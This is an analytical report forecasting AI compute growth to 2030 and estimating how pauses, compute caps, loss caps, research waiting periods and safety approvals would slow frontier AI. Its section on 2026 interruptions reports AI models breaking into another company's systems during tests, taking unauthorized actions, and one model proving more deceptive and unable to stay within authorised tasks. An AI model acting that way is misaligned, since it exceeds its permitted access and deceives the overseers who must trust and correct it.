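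The votes will also take time to have an effect, because most of the sites due in 2027 are already under construction. Similar state or federal restrictions would have a much larger effect, because developers couldn't avoid them by building in the next town. The estimate depends on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. A forecaster can replace it by adding up the planned megawatts in places that have voted for a ban.

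### Training data

Datasets for training language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates that people have published between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of text, and that developers could plausibly use all of it before 2027. Images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold, but at the present growth rate the extra data would last only another 2.3 years.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is easier to expand. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 37 trillion a year. Reasoning models need even less human text. To train its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens. This method works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and nobody knows how far the benefits extend beyond such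 fields.

The shortage of human text that the AI100 panel described has not yet slowed pretraining. Synthetic data takes compute to produce, so a shortage of text mostly adds to demand for chips. Through 2030, data is the input least likely to limit AI progress.

### Capital

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The analyst consensus is about $1.1 trillion for 2027, with almost no growth from then until 2030.

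Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their AI buildout from their own earnings. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that spending at five of them has been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, which put spending on course to catch up with cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If both were $777 billion in 2026 and kept growing at those rates, the companies would need about $365 billion of outside money in 2027 and over $1 trillion in 2028. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and leases.

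Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI construction. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Special-purpose companies borrow the money, buy the chips or construct the buildings, and repay the debt from lease payments that ultimately come from Anthropic. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, cover part of the loss if the payments stop. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest block of debt, which Broadcom supported, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller block without that support. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

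The Information presents the opposite view, that capital, not compute, is becoming the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and meeting the demand that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 could take almost $7 trillion. Analysts' consensus forecasts total about $5.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Both views can be right for different years, because the debt for 2026 and 2027 is largely in place and the debt for 2029 is not.

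### The financial evidence of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply after Epoch AI reached its conclusion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction after the Democrats' midterm victory.

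Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, and lenders may also ask for higher interest. Lower share prices don't cancel chip orders, and companies have already paid for much of what will open in 2027, so a loss of confidence would reduce capacity mainly from 2028. The sell-off is therefore a reason to lower forecasts for the end of the decade, but it should barely change forecasts for the next twelve months.

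Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that it had an operating loss of $567 million. The loss was only about 3% of revenue, and the company blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that Anthropic was short of compute more than customers. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47%, but at that rate revenue would still increase almost fivefold in a year.

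The larger risk comes from Anthropic's future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. They equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers can treat them as evidence of demand and build accordingly, but Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing fast. The total also doesn't measure compute, because it doesn't include yearly amounts or prices.

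Nvidia's results are the best evidence about compute in the near future. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with about 93% from data centres. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power than it did a year earlier, that means about 2.6 times as much compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry. Chips usually come into use one or two quarters after they are sold, so growth should continue at least into the first half of 2027, but past sales are weak evidence about 2028.

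### Epoch AI's lead-time forecast

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that compute would grow more slowly even if investors stayed confident. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors would rather increase spending in steps and check the returns after each one. But larger steps take longer, because AI companies have to build things they could previously rent or buy.

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Years from decision to use |
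|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Together, these steps add about a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to 2035.

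The shift is five years, although the increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion adds only 1.8 years of lead time, because the delays accumulate. A simple calculation comes close to Epoch AI's result. Each 2.2-fold step is about 0.34 of a tenfold increase, so it makes every later step 0.34 years longer. The time needed for s steps is then

t = s + 0.17 · s²

Reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps, or 5.3 years without the delays and 10.2 years with them. Epoch AI also considered it plausible that lead times would lengthen much less, by four months per tenfold increase. The same calculation would then put $1 trillion at about 2032.

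### Testing the forecast against 2026

By this calculation, OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, should have doubled in the first year instead of growing 2.2-fold. But growth in its spending sped up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, three times the 2025 figure. Yearly spending differs slightly from the value of the compute a company uses, but not by enough to hide a slowdown.

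Two assumptions were wrong. The largest sites opened in under two years, instead of the two to three in the table, and investors didn't wait for returns, as Anthropic's borrowing shows. Developers could start several sites at once, and rapid revenue from existing models gave investors some evidence of demand long before the new buildings opened.

The lead-time argument could still hold for larger steps. Restarting the calculation from $50 billion in mid-2026 moves the trillion-dollar date to late 2032. Building data centres faster does not shorten the four to five years needed for a new chip plant, and companies are now approaching the amounts at which they need new plants. The gap in planned sites before October 2027 and the consensus forecast of flat spending after 2027 are what we would expect if the argument is right, although neither has happened yet.

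### The case for continued growth to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, is more optimistic. It examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason why growth in any of them should end before 2030. Training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Training them would require clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

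The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The lead-time forecast covers all of a company's compute, while the other covers single training runs. These used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips in 2025, so they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. The report assumes that runs grow 4.5-fold a year and total capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, one run would need half of all capacity after about four and a half years. Runs could keep growing this fast for perhaps two years after 2027 before their share of capacity becomes a serious obstacle.

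The report allows for three kinds of exception to the smooth trend. Investors could lose confidence, or governments could regulate strictly, for example by capping compute. Chips or energy could run short. AI could also automate much of its own development, which might push growth above the trend. By December 2026 there were early signs of investor doubt, power shortages and AI speeding up research, so forecasters should no longer treat the smooth trend as clearly the most likely outcome. Part of the trend may already have changed, since Anthropic used comparatively little compute to train most of its 2026 models.

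### A supply forecast to 2030

The table converts the analysts' consensus into compute. It starts from the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assumes that new compute grows 2.5-fold in 2026, then grows with spending and a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. The estimates of power needs start from OpenAI's figures for 2025 and assume that performance per watt improves 30% a year.

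| Year | Hyperscaler spending | New compute, millions | Total at year-end, millions | Growth in total | New power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold | 25 GW |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 61 | 115 | 2.1-fold | 35 GW |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 87 | 202 | 1.8-fold | 38 GW |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 104 | 305 | 1.5-fold | 35 GW |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 147 | 452 | 1.5-fold | 38 GW |

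Compute keeps growing after spending levels off, but far more slowly. With flat spending, builders need about the same amount of new power each year. If new compute instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, builders would need about 90 GW and $2.9 trillion in 2028 alone. Money and power would both have to grow far beyond present plans, and more of one would not help without more of the other.

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected their compute to grow roughly fourfold in 2026. If growth continued at that pace, they would need 41% of the world's total at the end of 2027 and 93% at the end of 2028. Their growth almost certainly has to slow during 2028, unless total supply grows much faster than in the table.

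Compute might grow faster than the spending consensus implies, because analysts have underestimated spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for AI spending in 2026 rose by about half, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. If spending in 2028 is also 50% above the consensus, total compute would grow 2.1-fold that year instead of 1.8-fold. The forecast also depends on the estimate of performance per dollar. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, compute would grow about 1.65-fold in 2030.

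A reasonable central forecast is that compute at the leading developers grows about fourfold a year until the end of 2027 and about twofold a year from 2028. This halves the logarithmic growth rate, as in the earlier worked example, but the slowdown starts a year or more from now. The supply of chips and powered sites would limit growth first, then capital and power together. Hyperscalers will start to announce their spending plans for 2028 in 2027, and those figures are the most likely to change this forecast.

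## Estimating what each kind of pause or limit would do

The supply forecast assumes that developers use all the compute they can get. Deliberate limits would slow progress further, and how much would depend on which part of AI development they restrict. For example, a ban on training stronger models would stop capability growth, while a ban on releasing them would mostly hide that growth from the public. The table compares seven kinds of pause or limit, assuming that developers comply.

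| Instrument | What it limits | What keeps growing | Effect on frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause on frontier training | All training of stronger models | Stock of chips, efficiency of existing models | Stops |
| Rule that most compute must serve customers | Share of compute for research | Total compute, and research compute with it | Slows at once, then recovers |
| Cap on training compute | Size of a single training run | Algorithms, experiments, run-time reasoning | Slows once runs reach the cap |
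| Cap on pretraining loss | Strength of a model after its first training stage | RL, unused pretraining methods | Slows by an uncertain amount |
| Required gap before research use | AI's help with AI research | Training and public releases | Slows more as AI does more of the research |
| Approval after a safety assessment | Models that fail the assessment | Approved models, safety methods | Stops and starts |
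| Delayed public release | Public access | Nearly everything inside the company | Continues out of sight |

### Overhang and catch-up

Almost every limit lets unused compute, methods or models build up, and this overhang allows fast progress once the limit ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe three kinds of overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

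A compute overhang builds up when developers own chips that a rule bars them from using for capability research. They can reassign the chips as soon as the rule ends, but they still need months to run experiments and train a model. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that no frontier model uses yet. Developers need a new training run to benefit from these methods, and rivals might steal them in the meantime. An overhang of unreleased models consists of finished systems that developers are not yet allowed to use or sell, so it can turn into visible progress within days of the rule ending.

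AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for later catch-up to cancel the time gained by a limit: the limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and developers must be able to return to roughly the level they would have reached without it. If a limit stays in force and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter.

Suppose that a capability index normally gains 15 points a year and that a pause holds it still for 12 months, leaving it 15 points behind where it would have been. With no catch-up, growth resumes at the old pace. With partial or full catch-up, it resumes at three times the old pace until developers have closed half or all of that gap. The table shows points gained since the pause began.

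| Month | No pause | No catch-up | Partial catch-up | Full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| 36 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| Lasting delay | – | 12 months | 6 months | None |

Even if progress fully catches up after a pause, some capabilities still arrive late. The level due in month 6 arrives in month 14, and the level due in month 12 arrives in month 16. Only capabilities due from month 18 onwards arrive on time. The same pause can therefore delay one milestone by months and have no effect on a later one.

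How much lost progress developers can recover after a pause depends on which inputs grew during it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware accounts for about 55% of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and better algorithms for the other 45%. If a pause stopped research but not the construction of data centres, developers could recover at most about 55% of the lost progress, leaving a delay of five to six months. If it banned only large training runs and researchers kept finding better methods, developers could in principle recover nearly all of it.

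In practice, paused developers would probably recover less. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done a smaller one. A paused developer also misses the revenue, investment, staff and data that more capable models bring in. Partial catch-up is therefore the most reasonable default assumption for a year-long pause that ends abruptly.

Catch-up also leaves less time to study each new level of capability. With full catch-up, the index takes six months instead of 18 to climb 22.5 points. AI Impacts considers this harmful because time for safety work is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits that create some overhang. They think that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time before it, and that governments might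 loosen a limit gradually or never lift it.

### A full pause and limits on research compute

A government could enforce a full pause by requiring AI companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. This is the first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. Companies could not train frontier models, but their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and they might generate training data for later use. Capability would stay almost flat until the pause ended, then jump.

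Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, not as halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

A less drastic rule would let companies keep training models but limit the compute they use for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Some safety research also improves capabilities, and the project assumes that this is equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capability research.

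If a limit caps the percentage of compute a company can spend on research, its research compute can still grow as its total compute grows. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research. A 15% cap would cut that amount about fourfold. But the leading developers' compute is growing roughly fourfold a year, so after about 13 months the company would have as much research compute as before. The cap acts like a one-off setback of about a year, which matches Larsen and Dean's estimate of the delay. A company that starts with half its compute in research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would recover in about ten months.

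The stricter 70% and 25% minimums would leave the first company with the equivalent of 10% for capability research, a 6.4-fold cut. Its compute for this research would take 16 months to recover at fourfold growth, or about 20 months if growth slowed to twofold in 2028. The delay in capability could be shorter if human or AI labour can replace some of the missing experiments.

Under either rule, progress is slowest just after the limit starts. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness because most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels, when extra time is less valuable. It suggests that the government measure capability, for example with Epoch AI's index, and adjust the percentages in response. If total compute grew fourfold a year, the government would have to cut the permitted share by three-quarters each year to keep research compute constant.

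Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research slows capability progress only if that compute comes out of capability research. In the economic model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), capabilities arrive on the same dates if customers give up the compute instead, so forecasters should not assume that every safety rule causes delay. Such a rule could still lower risk. In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic assumption.

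Regulators would also need to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) call the boundary fuzzy in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, but they treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. If researchers can learn what works at the frontier from small experiments, exempting those experiments would weaken the cap.

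Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing nearly any limit on AI research requires audited reports of compute use, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If a company may use only 15% of its compute for research, secretly using another 5% would give it a third more research compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would shorten the company's setback by about two and a half months.

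### Caps on training compute

A cap on the size of a single training run has no effect until developers want to exceed it. As 机器之心 reports, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them.

A lower cap would slow progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone, with training compute held constant, could supply about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that frontier models gain each year. That implies a slowdown factor of about 1.8, though their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units implies factors from 1.1 to 5.5. The factor could be at the low end if developers used the freed compute for experiments. AI Impacts doubts that developers would switch from larger runs to algorithmic research, but companies now report that experiments compete with other work for compute.

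The cap would also have to fall over time to keep limiting capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations next year achieves what would take 3 × 10²⁶ today. Regulators could offset this by cutting the cap by two-thirds each year, but smaller runs are harder to detect. AI Impacts notes that monitoring also gets harder as the total supply of compute grows.

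Some capability gains come from reasoning at run time, so a rule that measures only pretraining misses them. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to run-time reasoning.

### The proposed cap on pretraining loss

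Better algorithms and larger training runs each lower a model's loss, so a cap on loss would cover both. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who, for this reason, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limits would use loss "and other measurements", and each would have a concrete condition for moving beyond it. One possible condition is having a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written chain of thought.

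Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about February 2027 and 0.68 by the end of March. A limit on loss in this range would start to affect OpenAI within months.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss the gains from RL and that companies could manipulate the figure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's example that a falling loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

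Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more effort into RL, which may carry a greater risk of training models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that Kaplan's reply also raises the concern that companies could spend the extra time finding better ways to train models, which would build up an algorithmic overhang.

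Kaplan does not reject common limits. According to 凤凰网科技, he wants developers to also track the capability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so he and Kaplan differ mainly on how much importance to give loss.

Another difficulty is that one numerical limit would restrict companies differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic, for example, splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this by testing all companies on a shared dataset.

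In December 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that a loss cap would help, but less than other pacing measures. It considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss than existing models for at least a few months. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that is better than people at AI research, and that AI could then build more capable systems despite the cap. The group would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited the build-up of unused pretraining methods.

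Past progress supports doubts about how much a loss cap would slow capability. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap during those years might have slowed progress very little. But large-scale RL was new for much of that time, and developers may already have made the easiest gains from it. A slowdown factor between one and two seems reasonable for the first year of a cap. The upper end assumes that pretraining now accounts for half of all progress, which nobody outside the companies can check.

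### A gap between building a model and using it

A waiting period lets a company train a stronger model but bars its researchers, for a set time, from using it to develop the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also discusses a freeze, which would permanently bar researchers from using models above a fixed capability level.

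The delay depends on how much better the newest model is at research than the one before it. Suppose that AI's growing help would double the pace of progress every six months. A 60-day gap would at first slow researchers to about 79% of the pace they could otherwise reach (2^(−1/3)), so a month's progress would take about 38 days. If newer models were no better at research, the gap would cause no delay. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, so banning AI from research entirely would slow progress by only about that factor today.

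*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model. The first two columns of results are Lifland's median estimates, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
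|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows at later milestones because AI does more of the research by then. It is still only about twice the length of the wait, since research continues with an only slightly worse model. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the extra year or two he hopes to gain from pacing. Extending their two results to a nine-month gap would give a delay of about 15 months, but that is a long way to extrapolate from two points. Both calculations use the same model, so their agreement does not confirm the model.

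Postponing training is much less effective if research continues, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the wait and then train a better model. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal have objected that capabilities could build up during a long gap without real-world feedback on whether the models are safe, and that it is hard to define when training ends. Auditors would also have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research. elifland and romeo find compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because caps slow progress immediately and waiting periods have more effect later.

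### Safety approval and delayed release

Under an approval rule, companies may train or use a new model only if an assessor finds the risk acceptable. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use and public release of frontier models. Capability would rise in steps under such a rule, with a plateau whenever a model failed its assessment.

A forecaster can estimate the average effect from three quantities. If a new generation normally takes g months, fails its assessment with probability p and then waits d months, the slowdown factor is

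N = 1 + p · d / g

With a new generation every four months, a 25% chance of failure and a three-month wait, N is about 1.2. With a 50% chance and a six-month wait, N is 1.75. The formula assumes that research stops during the wait. If research continues, developers will recover some of the lost time afterwards.

The AI Futures Project would base approval on a limit on the risk each company creates. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the government would set the limit at, for example, 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. A slower transition to very advanced AI would therefore need a lower monthly limit to keep the total risk the same.

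Unlike a fixed compute share, such a ceiling could slow progress most when the danger is greatest. It would also reward companies for using safer methods that make AI less efficient. But the assessors would be under pressure from the companies while judging risks that nobody can yet measure well. A forecaster has little basis for choosing p or d until regulators have assessed several generations of models.

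Delaying public release probably has a much smaller effect on frontier capability. AI Impacts notes that companies can keep learning to build more powerful models without releasing any, to the extent that they learn from training rather than deployment. Suppose a new rule delays every release by six months while the best internal model gains 15 points a year. The public would see no new models for six months, then growth at the usual pace, 7.5 points behind the best internal model.

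Release delays can slow progress indirectly, because companies earn less while they wait to sell a new model and may have less to spend on compute. If companies instead had to wait before using a new model for research, customers could get it before the company's own researchers did. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because society would have more time to respond.

### Pacing the US frontier

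The AI Futures Project suggests using its four options roughly in order of difficulty. A full pause would come first, as a stopgap. The government would then let training resume under either compute minimums or a required age for models used in research, but not both. It would move to a risk ceiling once competent assessors existed. The AI Futures Project recommends strict limits by about the time AI can fully automate coding, and trials before then, starting with a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety. It expects limits in the United States alone to gain at most about a year, because foreign rivals would catch up.

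The group also believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post objects that no existing statute authorises this. Agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and no statute explicitly covers compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps.

The closest existing powers are a poor fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president act in declared emergencies, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the comment cites, that the act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Court weighed against the government the fact that no earlier president had used the act in this way, and no president has used it to slow down a technology either. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production,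 but Congress designed it to increase factory output rather than to limit what data centres do.

Even with a legal basis, an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and a court could then suspend it. If Congress first has to pass a new statute, the commenter estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, which means 2030 to 2032 if the process starts in August 2026. The AI Futures Project's median dates for the automation of coding range from 2027 to 2030.

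That estimate is reasonable for ordinary legislation but too long for an emergency. Another reader replies that Congress passed some laws within days, both after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress could also write a simple limit into a statute, which would leave less for an agency to decide. Companies can act sooner without a new law, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. However, Amodei warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support.

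When a pause or limit starts can matter more than what kind it is. If coding would otherwise be fully automated in 2028, a strict compute cap starting in 2030 would be too late to delay it, while a much weaker voluntary limit in 2027 could.

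## Judging whether governments and companies will hold back

These limits slow AI only if somebody adopts them, and early requests to do so failed. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched a new AI developer, xAI, a few months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter.

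Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A conditional pause had more support. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in a letter that quoted several AI companies' own promises to hold back. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had just applied its "critical" threshold to its Astra model. The company locked the model down and added precautions, but it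 had no interest in an extended pause and still planned to release Astra soon. Because each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, these promises are weak evidence that any of them will pause for long.

### The interruptions of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company leads.

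On 28 July, employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and 1,171 of them soon signed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three quarters of those listed worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the statement is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry.

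The first training pauses followed security incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause covered only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic announced the pause after most of this training had resumed, so there may have been other pauses that were never made public.

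Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months for a new model.

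On 30 November, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using new models for research. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

The table gives estimates of the most progress each interruption could have prevented, assuming that all progress stopped while it lasted and that capability otherwise rose by 15 index points a year. It counts Anthropic's "several weeks" as six.

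| Interruption | What stopped | Length | Upper limit on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | 1.7 points |
| OpenAI, October to November | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to 2 months | 2.5 points, for the public only |
| Anthropic, from November | Next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 points for six weeks |

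All of these estimated effects are smaller than the 3-point uncertainty in a leading model's score, and the true effects were probably far smaller because other work continued. Lifland's estimate of two or three days for the pretraining delay equals about 0.1 points. Anthropic's internal models improved quickly between August and November despite its pause.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The interruptions show that a leading developer will accept a short delay after an incident or a failed test, but they provide no example of one accepting a long delay.

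### What governments have enacted and refused

No government had capped frontier training by December 2026. The table separates rules that affect how companies develop models from rules that apply when they release or use them.

| | Development | Release or use | Rejected, revoked or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal limit; some states require safety frameworks | Some states require published test results | California's 2024 bill, a federal reporting rule, drafts in Congress |
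| European Union | Notification of large training runs, risk assessment | Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Proposed delay to rules on high-risk uses |
| United Kingdom | No statutory limit | Voluntary testing of frontier models | Law promised in 2024 |
| China | No cap on training | Security assessment before many public launches | No general AI law |

American policy on AI development loosened before 2026. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training their largest models and to be able to shut those models down. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order under which companies reported their largest training runs to the federal government.

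California and New York have since passed narrower laws that require developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September, the sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

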